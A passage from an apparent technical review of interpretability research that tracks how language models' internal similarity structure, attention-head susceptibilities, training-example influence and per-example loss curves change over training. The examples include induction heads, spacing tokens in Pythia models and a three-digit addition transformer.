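| 9,000 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token | Types still mostly mixed, but a cluster of spacing tokens has split off |
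| 17,500 | Induction heads begin to form | Thicker, with the types in separate stripes |
| 49,900 | Not established | Stripes remain, and the spacing cluster has rejoined the rest |

In another stage, between the first two rows, the model learns longer patterns, including some with gaps. Between steps 900 and 9,000, each type's average susceptibilities changed quickly, and word starts and word endings moved towards opposite ends of the cloud. Baker and colleagues suggest that the main direction reflects how text divides into words, which is also one of the first problems for an infant learning a language.

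### When induction tokens separate

An induction pattern is a repeated pair of tokens. Wang and colleagues count only pairs whose second token follows the first at most 5 per cent of the time in general, and they exclude very common tokens such as "the". Otherwise the model could predict the second token from general frequency, without using the pair's earlier occurrence.

The mechanism needs a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. The previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head can then find where the current token last occurred and copy the token that followed it. In the main training run, two heads in each layer fill these roles, and a third first-layer head, which attends to the current token, also takes part.

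Baker and colleagues analysed each layer of the finished model separately and found that these five heads all had positive weights on PC2, while all the others had negative ones. In the data, PC2 separates induction tokens from word endings. The researchers didn't specify in advance which heads or tokens belonged together, so the match with earlier studies is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect how the model makes its predictions. A third component also partly matched the heads that predict closing brackets, though less clearly.

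Induction tokens separate from the other types between the second and third checkpoints. At step 9,000, the types show no order across the width of the cloud, but by step 17,500 induction tokens lie along one side. Among induction tokens alone, the share of variation along PC2 rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent.

This number supports the picture, but it measures how widely the induction tokens spread out rather than how far they are from the other tokens. It could also rise because the induction tokens had become more alike along PC1. Wang and colleagues also plot how induction tokens and all other tokens are distributed along PC2, and the induction tokens stand out more at the later step. Dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups would measure the split directly.

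Three older indicators also show when the same development happens. The prefix score measures how much a head attends to the correct earlier position in repeated text. The in-context learning score measures how much better the model predicts late in a text than near its beginning. K-composition, computed from the weights alone, measures how strongly the output of the previous-token heads feeds into the induction heads' keys.

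| Indicator | First reported change | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | Around step 2,000 | Steeper from about step 8,500 |
| Average susceptibility of induction tokens | Around step 2,000 | Rapid from some point before step 10,000 |
| PC2's share among induction tokens | Not reported | Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 |
| Prefix and in-context learning scores | Not reported | Mostly between about steps 8,500 and 17,500 |

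(The paper puts the start of the last stage in the table at step 8,500 in one place and at 9,000 in another.)

Similarity and ability both changed most during the same period of about 8,500 steps, a sixth of the whole run, and the published comparison can't show which changed first within it. The slow change from step 2,000 looks like an early sign, and encouragingly, a measure based on weights alone starts to change at the same time. But Wang and colleagues say only that most of the change in the two scores came later, so the scores may also have risen slowly from step 2,000.

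The in-context learning score is also a broad measure of ability, since a model can use earlier text in many ways besides copying. The loss on the second token of each induction pattern, measured at the same checkpoints, would correspond more closely to the tokens whose similarity changed.

Even as the model learned to predict induction tokens, their average susceptibility rose, towards what Baker and colleagues call suppression. They conclude that the induction heads express these tokens and that the other heads tend to suppress them. That may be right, but the case of token C allows a simpler reading. If most heads contribute nothing to copying, induction tokens will score positive in those heads even if nothing is suppressing them.

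### The cluster of spaces

The other large change involves spacing tokens, which are spaces, line breaks or tabs. They are common because the model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens and a space is often its own token. In some kinds of text, such as computer code, they are the most frequent type of token.

Near the start of training, spacing tokens are scattered along the whole cloud. From around step 1,000 their average susceptibility falls, so they move towards the end where most heads help with the prediction. By step 9,000, one group has left the main cloud completely. At step 17,500 the group is attached again at one end, and by the end of training it is attached at both ends. Wang and colleagues call the result the "spacing fin".

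This group consists of tokens that follow other spacing tokens, typically a space after a row of spaces. In the finished model, tokens further out in the fin have more spacing tokens before them on average. At the rim, some have hundreds before them, and the longest run in the sample has 665. This order suggests that the model keeps some count of the spaces immediately before a token.

The reattachment doesn't mean the model stopped making the distinction. At the first end, spaces that follow only a few other spaces lie between single spaces and those in long rows. A clustering rule would record a split and then a merger, although the final arrangement carries more information about the number of spaces than the detached cluster seems to. The attachment at the other end is harder to explain, because the neighbouring tokens there are line breaks.

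Nobody had described this structure in the model before, and Wang and colleagues don't know how it works. They suspect that it involves many heads. If so, a method that disturbs one head at a time may miss part of it. For example, when Ji and colleagues tested the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on matching brackets, removing all eight heads of the first layer together had a far larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

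The paper also doesn't measure an ability that would correspond to the cluster. To compare the timing of the split with when such an ability develops, someone would need to plot the model's loss on spacing tokens, sorted by the length of the preceding row, over the same checkpoints.

### Four training runs

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more runs, with different starting weights and a different order of training batches. In all four runs, the same types of token ended up in the same parts of the picture, induction tokens separated from word endings, and a fin of spacing tokens appeared. The average susceptibilities followed similar curves, though they differed more towards the end.

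Different heads do the same work in different runs. With heads numbered from 0, the induction heads in the second layer are 6 and 7 in the first run, 0 in the second, 6 in the third, and 1 and 3 in the fourth. Comparing the runs head by head would therefore have shown little agreement. Comparing the arrangement of tokens avoids this problem, just as comparing similarity matrices avoids having to match neurons.

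The history of the spacing cluster varies more between runs. In the first two, it detached from the main cloud and later reattached. Wang and colleagues did not see it detach in the other two, but they looked at the same steps in every run even though the stage boundaries differ slightly, so they could have missed a brief separation. All four runs end with the fin. The comparison rests largely on looking at pictures, and a score for how well two arrangements agree, such as the triplet index of Soares and colleagues, would make it more precise.

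### Can UMAP invent a cluster?

Much of this history depends on UMAP pictures. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours in the original space, then positions the points in two or three dimensions to keep linked points close. No such drawing can preserve every distance. It is a poor guide to how far apart distant groups are, and it tends to show dense and sparse regions as equally dense. If the number of neighbours is too small, UMAP can also split a continuous cloud into clusters that don't exist in the original space.

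Wang and colleagues ran UMAP with 45 neighbours for the published pictures. They also tried values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, varied how tightly UMAP could pack the points, and dismissed anything that didn't appear every time. They report that the detached spacing cluster stayed separate with 125 neighbours.

Some of the findings don't depend on UMAP. For example, induction tokens shift along PC2, and the average susceptibility of a spacing token changes steadily with the number of spacing tokens before it.

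A plot of the first three principal components is more familiar than UMAP, but it can hide clusters. In such a plot of the finished model, the fin's tokens sit in the middle of the other spacing tokens, so whatever distinguishes them must lie in PC4 or beyond, where each component accounts for a third of a per cent of the variation or less. The paper doesn't measure how separate the cluster is in the original 16 dimensions at each checkpoint. Such a measurement would help establish when the fin separated, because UMAP might draw the cluster as attached at one step and detached at the next even if the gap changed gradually.

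Errors could also come from the sampling. Wang and colleagues sampled 400 sets of weights per head, from four chains of 100. Even if the draws were independent, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be off by about 0.05. At early checkpoints, the samples can drift towards lower loss, as with the loss kernel. With these sampling settings and little curvature, the drift exceeds the spread of a single weight once the gradient of the average loss is longer than about 0.6. The threshold for the image network is about 3.

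### Finding clusters without a picture

In a later study, *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a clustering rule instead of a picture. They computed susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, which is smaller than all eight sizes in the original Pythia release. They used 780,000 tokens in context and 32 parts of the network, so each token is a point with 32 coordinates. They subtracted each token's average over the 32 parts to remove the component shared by all parts, which would otherwise dominate every distance between tokens.

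Next, they linked each point to its 45 nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer ones. A good cluster has strong links inside and weak links to the rest, and its conductance measures this:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S)=\frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\,\mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}$$

Here w(S, S̄) is the total weight of the links between the group S and all other points, and vol(S) is the sum of the link weights of its members, with links inside the group counted twice. If vol(S) is 1,000 and w(S, S̄) is 100, the conductance is 0.1. A small group chosen at random has a conductance near 1, because almost all its links lead outside the group.

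Nobody can check every possible group, so the search starts from one random point. A random walk follows the links and, at each step, jumps back to the start with a probability of 0.001. Frequently visited points belong to the same neighbourhood as the start. The algorithm adds points from most to least visited and stops where the conductance is lowest.

If the best group contains nearly everything the walk reached, the starting point lay in the dense main cloud, and the algorithm sets those points aside. It also ignores groups of fewer than 20 points. It repeats this from a new, unprocessed point until less than 0.1 per cent of the points remain. Unlike k-means, this procedure doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave most of a cloud unclustered.

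It found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in different clusters from one that marks italics, and an opening bracket after a function name is separate from one that begins "(a)" in a list. Other clusters group different tokens that are used in the same way, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would", or variable names after a multiplication sign. A language model described the clusters, and the researchers reviewed its descriptions. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their members.

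### Three tests of the 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues checked whether another method finds the same groups by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features. None were available for Pythia-14M, so they used some that other researchers had trained on the 70-million-parameter model. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80 per cent of the examples they sampled. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a match. Nearly all the matching features were active on fewer than 5 per cent of tokens from other clusters, so they weren't simply responding to everything.

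But a match doesn't always confirm the fine distinction. A feature that responds to every opening bracket would match the cluster of brackets after function names and still be inactive on most tokens in other, randomly chosen clusters. The match would confirm the distinction only if the feature also stayed inactive on opening brackets in lists.

In the second test, Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and measured the conductance of the original groups in each. Conductance was well below 1 in every model, so tokens that were neighbours in the smallest model tended to remain neighbours. New searches in the larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, distances become noisier with more dimensions, and models that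 respond to more patterns may have less sharply separated groups.

Sampling is a serious concern for the largest models, because Ji and colleagues had trouble with it in the 1-billion-parameter model. Results for those models should include a check that the sampled networks still behave like the original.

In the third test, Gordon and colleagues left the loss out of the sampling, so the weights varied by plain random noise around the checkpoint. The search then found only 288 clusters in Pythia-14M. These were smaller on average (567 members against 976), and their tokens were less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks, which had formed separate groups, were now mixed. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss contributes real information. But without the loss to constrain them, the weights can move further in harmful directions, so the noisy networks may simply have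 been more damaged. A comparison with weaker noise would help to decide between these explanations.

The untrained model would be a further control, since the loss kernel could group images by label even before training. Something similar could happen with text. If a change in a head makes "(" more likely, the losses on many occurrences of "(" fall together, whether or not the model has learned anything about brackets. This effect could partly explain clusters with a single shared token and their persistence in larger models. It can't easily explain clusters that group different tokens or that separate different uses of the same token.

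### Why a cluster should appear during training

Gordon and colleagues also explain why clusters should form. Their explanation uses a table with a column for every context and a row for every possible next token, where each entry is the probability that the token follows that context in real text. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into modes, as it did with the table of items and properties in the linear network. Each mode pairs a pattern over contexts with a pattern over next tokens.

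Their example has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. The first is always followed by a capitalised word and the second always by a line break. The third is followed by either with equal probability. One mode, with a strength of 0.71, describes what the contexts have in common. The other, with a strength of 0.58, contrasts capitalised words with line breaks. The ambiguous context has a value of zero in this second mode because it favours neither.

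Each token in its context then has a propensity for each mode, which says how far that mode accounts for the token's appearance there. In the example, a capitalised word after the first context has a propensity of 0.71 for the common mode and 0.87 for the contrast. After the ambiguous context, the same word has propensities of 0.71 and 0. The list of susceptibilities for a token is a sum over modes:

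$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

The propensity s_αβ combines the context pattern of mode α with the token pattern of mode β, and χ_αβ is the model's response to that combination. The last term is the same for every token. Gordon and colleagues expect the terms with α = β to matter most.

The text determines the propensities, which stay fixed during training, while the responses change as the model learns. If we keep only the terms with α = β, the two capitalised words differ by 0.87 times the model's response to the contrast. They are the same point before the model responds to the contrast, and they move apart as the response grows. Many tokens with a strong propensity for the same mode will move in the same direction, so a cluster should form when the model's response to a pattern in the data grows.

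Part of this prediction is true by construction, because the sum is an exact identity. But it could be false that the members of each cluster in a real model share a dominant mode, or that the response to a mode starts near zero and grows as the model learns the pattern. Both claims are hard to check directly, because computing the modes requires the true probability of every next token after every context.

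To support the second claim, Gordon and colleagues cite the 3-million-parameter model, where the average susceptibilities of induction tokens and other token types were small at first and then grew quickly. The researchers had defined these types beforehand. The 510 clusters come only from trained models, so *Towards Spectroscopy* doesn't test whether clusters appear across checkpoints when the theory predicts.

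Such a test could reuse the method from the comparison with larger models. A researcher could measure the conductance of the 510 groups at earlier checkpoints of Pythia-14M, including step 0. Each cluster's onset would be the checkpoint at which its conductance first crosses a fixed threshold, and the loss on the same tokens would show when the model learned to predict them. The main obstacle is computing time. Gordon and colleagues used 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs for Pythia-14M, and their runs took up to five days per model, so ten checkpoints could take up to 50 days on the same hardware.

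## Influence between training examples over time

The susceptibility of an attention head describes how the head responds when a token becomes slightly more frequent in the data. A related measure, the influence of one example on another, is how much the loss on the second would change if the first counted slightly more in training. Researchers usually measure influence once, in the finished model. Lee and colleagues measured it throughout training and found that an example can first lower a network's loss on another example and later raise it. A table of influences between all pairs of inputs is also a similarity matrix, so these reversals can show clusters splitting.

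### Influence as a covariance

Suppose each example i enters the total training loss with a weight β_i, which is normally 1. The Bayesian influence function, which Kreer and colleagues adapted to single checkpoints, is the rate at which the expected loss on example j changes as β_i increases:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_j]}{\partial\beta_i}\Big|_{\beta=1}=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)$$

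The expectation and the covariance are taken over the localised posterior around the checkpoint. The two expressions are equal because raising β_i by a small amount δ multiplies the probability of each weight setting by exp(−δℓ_i), up to normalisation. This makes settings with a high loss on i less likely, so if the same settings also have a high loss on j, the expected loss on j falls.

For example, the posterior might contain only two weight settings, each with probability 50 per cent. The loss on i is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, while the loss on j is 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The covariance is 0.5, so the influence is −0.5. If β_i rises from 1 to 1.1, the probability of the second setting falls to 45 per cent, and the expected loss on j falls from 1.5 to 1.45. This change of −0.05 is 0.1 times the influence.

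Influence is negative when one example helps with the other and positive when it does harm. The influence matrix is the negative of the loss kernel, and its normalised form is −R, where R is the correlation between the two losses.

To test how well these influences predict the effects of retraining, Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image network on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the resulting losses with the predicted ones. The Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation that relies on the Hessian. But it did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. The measure still finds sensible pairs of tokens in larger models. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, for instance, it links "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three".

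### Why influence should peak during a transition

Lee and colleagues derive their predictions from singular learning theory, which studies models whose loss is flat in some directions around its minimum. As a learner receives more data, it can switch abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex one. With n examples, the posterior favours the solution with the smaller value of nL + λ log n, where L is the solution's average loss and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. If the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its coefficient is 5 higher, the posterior favours the simple solution up to about 4,200 examples and the complex one after that. Near the switch, the posterior gives substantial weight to both.

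The law of total covariance then separates the covariance of two losses into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=\underbrace{\pi_U\,\mathrm{Cov}_U+\pi_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_V}_{\text{within the phases}}+\underbrace{\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})}_{\text{between the phases}}$$

U and V are the two solutions, or phases, π is the probability of a phase, and μ is an example's mean loss in that phase. If one example's mean loss differs by 2 between the phases and the other's differs by 1 in the same direction, the second part adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 when the phases are equally likely. It adds 0.18 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of the transition, most strongly for the examples whose mean losses differ most between the phases.

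Influence can also change sign. If the covariance within both phases is −0.2, each example harms the other before and after the transition. When the two phases are equally likely, the total covariance is 0.3, so the examples temporarily help each other. But influence doesn't always peak during the transition. If the covariance is 0 within the first phase and 3 within the second, the total increases from start to finish.

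This argument is about a posterior that changes as data accumulate, but a training run moves a single set of weights. The localised posterior around a checkpoint covers both phases only if they lie close together. Lee and colleagues say the main gap in their theory is the link between these two kinds of learning.

### Dog, cat, sparrow and pine

The first test uses the two-layer linear network that learns a hierarchy of categories. The data consist of eight items with 15 properties. Animals divide into mammals and birds, and mammals divide into dog and cat. The plants divide in the same way. The network has 50 hidden neurons and trains for 10,000 epochs from very small initial weights.

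While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on the dog improved its performance on the sparrow and worsened it on the pine. Once the network had to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog worsened its performance on the sparrow. Lee and colleagues also plotted the items' hidden activations over time with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page so that the distances between them resemble the distances between the activations. The harm from training on the dog peaked three times, for different items, and each peak coincided with a branching of the paths in this plot.

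The reversal follows from the network's remaining errors. Every item has its own input, so two items share only the second layer of weights. The dot product of their loss gradients is therefore

$$\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j=(e_i\cdot e_j)\,(h_i\cdot h_j)$$

where e lists an item's errors on all the properties and h is its hidden activation. If every branch of the tree has one property, which makes 15 in all, the cosines between the errors are as follows:

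| The network has learned | Dog and cat | Dog and sparrow | Dog and pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what all items share | 0.53 | 0.06 | −0.41 |
| Also animals against plants | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Also mammals against birds | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the network predicts the mammal property with a value of 0.5 for every animal. The dog needs a higher value and the sparrow a lower one, but their hidden activations are still the same, with a cosine similarity of 1, so a training step for one increases the loss on the other. In this network, a loss-based measure can therefore show that a split is coming while the activations still form one cluster.

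The same formula offers a simpler explanation for the peaks. Training on the dog can't worsen predictions for the sparrow much until the two share sizeable hidden activations, and it stops worsening them once the network has learned to tell mammals from birds. The effect must therefore be greatest somewhere in between, whether or not the posterior covers two phases. The linear network confirms that influence peaks at transitions, but not the theory's explanation for it.

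### Removing the dog for 100 epochs

These covariances followed a pattern similar to the effects of retraining without an example, such as the dog. Lee and colleagues also derived curves from the equations of the linear network, and these had much the same shape. But the agreement with retraining is partly due to selection, because they tried many settings for the sampler and published the curve that correlated best with retraining. The best settings had strong localisation, which moves the measure towards plain gradient similarity.

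Leaving an item out of the whole run can't show when the item mattered. A second experiment removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting at a different point in each run, and added up the change in loss during those epochs. Removing the dog harmed learning of the cat most around epoch 3,000, roughly when the dog's measured influence on the cat was most helpful. Removing it helped most around epoch 6,000, roughly when that influence was most harmful. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier, as expected if the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

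These windows are better evidence that timing matters, because the same item had opposite effects at different times. But they show only the immediate effect, and Lee and colleagues don't report whether the network still differed at the end of training.

### Token classes in Pythia

For language, Lee and colleagues computed influences between single tokens in the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, using 600 text sequences of 55 tokens each. One round of sampling gives the losses on all tokens, and therefore every pairwise influence. They sorted tokens into word parts, word endings, formatting such as line breaks, left delimiters such as "(", right delimiters such as ")", and the second tokens of induction patterns. Then they averaged the normalised influence for each pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens, which would be similar for trivial reasons.

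Induction tokens began to have a stronger positive influence on one another at about step 128, after roughly 270 million tokens of training. The effect grew until about step 30,000, or 63 billion tokens, and then weakened. Lee and colleagues note that earlier research on the induction circuit in Pythia found a similar rise and fall.

Very early in training, learning from left delimiters helped the model predict right delimiters, and vice versa, but each class soon came to harm prediction of the other. This resembles the pattern for the dog and the sparrow, since a model first has to learn where any bracket is likely, and then which kind. However, when the researchers also sorted delimiters by shape, opening and closing curly brackets came to help each other as training went on. The same was true of square brackets and of angle brackets, but not of parentheses.

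As a check on the classes, each token's class was predicted from the 30 tokens that influenced it most. These predictions generally improved during training, and by the end they beat chance for every class. The influences therefore reflect differences between classes that the model learns during training.

The date of the change at step 128 is less certain than the dates of the later changes. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 64 and 128 or between 128 and 256. The loss is also still falling fast at step 128, so the sampled weights may drift, and the listed settings don't discard the first steps of each chain. The drift should affect all classes, so a change that appears only among induction tokens is better evidence of a real change than a rise across all classes.

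### Induction with closer checkpoints

The public checkpoints were too far apart to follow induction in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Each probe sequence consisted of random tokens followed by the same tokens again, so a model can predict only the second half, by copying the first. No two sequences shared any tokens.

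The correlation between losses in the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. Correlations involving the first halves stayed low. This is stronger evidence than the results from the public checkpoints, because the sequences have no tokens in common that could explain the rise, and a general drift in the losses would have raised the other correlations too.

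They also tracked the induction score, which measures how strongly an attention head copies in this way. The score of the future induction heads began to rise just before the correlation did, according to the text, or at the same time, according to the plot's caption. Either way, the model did not start treating these tokens as similar before the mechanism began to form. This makes sense because two repeated tokens depend on the same weights only once the model uses those weights to predict both.

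### Extra induction data at different times

If influence shows when a model can learn from certain data, extra weight on those data should work best at that time. Lee and colleagues tested this in a 3-million-parameter transformer that trained for 15,000 steps. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by 4 for a window of 500 steps. All runs had the same starting weights and the same order of data, and a control run had no extra weight. (The paper mentions five such runs but lists six windows.)

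| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Late or unstable formation, or none |
| 2,000–2,500 | Little change, though the score stayed high for longer after its peak |
| 3,000–3,500 | Faster formation |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Sharp rise in the score during the window |

In the control run, induction heads formed at about step 7,000, and the score peaked at step 9,000. With extra weight at the right time, heads formed as early as step 5,000. The effect of the windows matched the influence between induction tokens in the control run. That influence fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then quickly, which means the tokens increasingly helped one another.

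The experiment shows that the same extra weight can delay a mechanism or bring it forward, depending on when the model receives it. It is weaker evidence that influence is the best guide to when to add that weight. Influence mostly fell as training went on, and later windows worked better, so any other quantity that changed steadily over the same steps would have predicted the same order. One such quantity might be the strength of the previous-token heads, which the induction heads need before they can work. The runs also used the same seed, and another seed might move the boundaries between harmful and helpful windows.

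### Comparing influence across checkpoints

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, do not assume that influence values at different checkpoints are comparable, as a curve of influence over training would require. They reject this assumption because the gradients, the curvature and the localised posterior all change with the checkpoint, so each value measures influence only locally, at its own checkpoint. They study how fine-tuning affects whether language models refuse to answer unanswerable questions. At each checkpoint, they compare the influence of a training example's original answer with that of a rewritten one, using the same sampled weights for both. They then look only at whether this difference persists during training.

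Normalising covariances into correlations solves part of the problem by removing differences in scale. If the sampled losses vary twice as widely at a later checkpoint but the examples are related just as before, every covariance becomes four times as large, while the correlations stay the same. Lee and colleagues used correlations for the language models, so a simple change of scale can't explain those results.

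The correlation between two losses can change even if their shared component stays the same. Suppose two losses share a component with a variance of 1, and each has a separate component with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.5. If the variance of each separate component grows to 3, the correlation drops to 0.25. The decline among induction tokens after step 30,000 could therefore mean that the model relies less on copying, or that it has learned more about each token individually.

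Changes of sign don't depend on scale, but they can still mislead. Drift at early checkpoints adds a positive covariance to all pairs, so as it fades, a pair that was always in mild conflict can appear to switch from helping to harming. Subtracting the average correlation over all pairs at the same checkpoint would show whether the relationship between the left and right delimiters reversed, or whether their correlation changed sign only because the drift faded.

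Luo and colleagues also found that influence can be a poor predictor of the effect of changing the data. They used EK-FAC to select the most influential 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers worked much better, and better than rewriting random examples. If influence changes sign during training, a ranking from a single point could easily fail to predict the effect of a change that lasts the whole run. They don't test this explanation.

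### Progress towards the final weights

Nishida and colleagues studied 18 Pythia training runs, which differed in model size, starting weights or data order. To avoid changing targets, they use the final weights as a fixed reference and define an example's contribution as how much it reduces the squared distance to those weights. If a single weight starts at 4 and ends at 10, a step from 4 to 5 reduces the squared distance from 36 to 25, a contribution of 11. A step from 9 to 10 contributes only 1.

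In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1 per cent of examples moved the model away from its final weights, but this share rose to between 8 and 10 per cent near the end. Some of the late decline in the average contribution is built into the measure, because a model close to its final weights has little distance left to cover, as the example with one weight shows.

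The text that contributed most also changed. The hardest-to-predict fifth of examples accounted for about 25 per cent of the total contribution (after rescaling) in the middle of training, up from 20 per cent at the start. The shift from literary to technical texts is less uniform than the headline result suggests. In the two smallest models, technical texts became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end, the opposite of what happened in the larger models. Nishida and colleagues suspect that small models go through the same stages more slowly.

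The peak at step 40,000 and the peak in influence among induction tokens at step 30,000 come from models that differ a hundredfold in size, and Nishida and colleagues find that the timing depends on size. The closeness of the two peaks is therefore weak evidence that they are connected.

The ranking of examples also depends on which checkpoint is used as the destination. When Nishida and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 140,000 instead of the final one at 143,000, the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997. With step 120,000 the correlation was 0.57, and with step 30,000 it was −0.55. The negative value is partly to be expected, because four of the five training intervals they tested came after step 30,000, so moving towards that checkpoint meant going back to an earlier point in training. They also tried a measure based on the loss on a chosen type of text. Its results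 depended on the type, and it didn't consistently show the shift from literary to technical texts.

An experiment with single examples raises a further doubt about distance between weights. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models using eight random seeds. For 24 of them, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536; the other eight were controls. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of two passages of ordinary prose predicted that passage slightly better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, they could no longer detect this advantage.

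The distance between the models' weights followed the opposite pattern. Fifty steps after the change, a model and its control were still very close, but by the end they were 44 per cent as far apart as two models with different seeds. The distance was almost the same whether the row contained prose or random characters. Speck and Shepard conclude that distance between weights is a misleading proxy for influence on behaviour.

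Their result means that a text can move the weights without the model learning anything lasting. It doesn't refute the 18-run study, which measures movement in a particular direction and averages over many examples. Tracking the loss on new literary and technical texts at the same checkpoints would show whether the model also learns to predict them in that order.

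## Grouping examples by when their loss falls

Researchers can also define similarity directly from the loss on individual examples, by treating two examples as similar if the model learns them at the same time. They record each example's loss at every checkpoint and cluster the resulting curves. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) refines this approach to find skills that a model learns suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly.

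### How a smooth average hides sudden drops

Suppose a training text contains 50 equally common groups of examples, each depending on a different skill. A group's loss stays at 3 until the model begins to learn the skill, then falls to 1 within 200 steps. If the model starts learning a new skill every 100 steps, two groups are improving at almost any moment, and the average loss falls in a nearly straight line from 3 to 1 over 5,100 steps. Each group's loss drops 25 times as fast as the average during its 200 steps, but the average doesn't show when those steps occur.

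Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, found sudden changes of this kind in language models. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different seeds and data orders, and recorded the loss on each of a million tokens in context at 222 checkpoints per run. The loss on a single token often jumped up or down while the loss on the whole corpus fell smoothly. Many of these jumps recurred across the runs, so they weren't caused by a particular batch.

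Clustering examples by loss can recover skills that clustering by embedding does not. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) used k-means to sort 500 examples from a synthetic task with known skills into five clusters. Clusters based on losses from ten training runs matched the skills with 61 per cent accuracy. Clusters based on a pretrained model's embeddings reached about 25 per cent, little better than guessing. But each run used a different random mixture of skills, so the losses probably reflected which training data helped which examples as well as when the model learned them.

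Clustering raw loss curves works less well when an example depends on several skills. Suppose a model learns to add the tens digits of two numbers at step 500 and the hundreds digits at step 800, and each time the loss on those digits falls by 1.5. At step 1,500 it learns to carry, which lowers the loss by 0.3 on every digit that receives a carry. The raw curves would cluster by digit position because the early drops are five times as large, and the clusters would not reveal the later drop shared by the tens and hundreds digits that receive a carry.

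### Dividing each example's loss among directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues' solution, projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), separates the drops in an example's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving at the time. They assume that each skill depends on movement in a particular direction in weight space.

To choose the directions, they compute the Hessian of the average training loss at regular intervals. Each time, they add the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding those they already have. They expect these directions to be meaningful because the gradients of different examples vary most along them. But the weights can also oscillate along such a direction without the model learning anything, so they discard any direction that raises the average loss over the whole run.

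They then divide each example's change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints among the directions:

$$P_t(x,b)=m\,\big(b\cdot g(x)\big)+\tfrac12\,\kappa(x)\,m^2$$

Here P is the part of the change in example x's loss that POLCA attributes to b, a direction of length one. The number m is how far the weights moved along b between checkpoint t and the next one. The gradient of the example's loss is g(x), so its dot product with b is the slope of that loss along b. The last term corrects for curvature, with κ(x) as an estimate of how sharply the example's loss curves along b:

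$$\kappa(x)=\kappa(X)\cdot\frac{b\cdot\Delta g(x)}{b\cdot\Delta g(X)}$$

In this formula, X is the whole dataset, and Δg is the change in a gradient between the two checkpoints. The fraction converts the dataset's curvature into an estimate for the single example. (The main text prints losses in the fraction, but the derivation in the appendix uses gradients, and only gradients have a dot product with b.)

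For example, if the loss on a token has a slope of −3 along b and the weights move 0.1 in that direction, the first term is −0.3. If the token's curvature is 20, the correction is 20/2 × 0.1² = 0.1, so POLCA attributes a 0.2 drop in loss to this direction. In practice the correction made little difference.

Adding up these values from the start of training gives a curve for each example and direction, the projected loss:

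$$L_b(x,t)=\sum_{i<t}P_i(x,b)$$

In the invented example, the tens and hundreds digits with a carry would have the same projected loss curve along a direction that only carrying uses, with a drop of 0.3 at step 1,500. For each direction, the researchers remove the examples whose projected loss rises and cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN. This algorithm groups densely packed points, leaves isolated ones unassigned, and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Because the researchers cluster each direction separately, a token can belong to one cluster for its position and another for carrying.

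Projected loss can drop suddenly without a sudden improvement in the model's predictions. The actual change in loss is the sum of the changes along all directions, so a fall of 0.5 along one direction can be offset by a total rise of 0.5 along the others. If the actual loss on a cluster stays smooth while its projected loss drops, movement in other directions must be offsetting the drop.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

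In the first experiment, a three-layer transformer with about 9 million parameters learned to add two three-digit numbers over 10,000 steps. The experiment used a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. The probe set was 1,250 sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 tokens.

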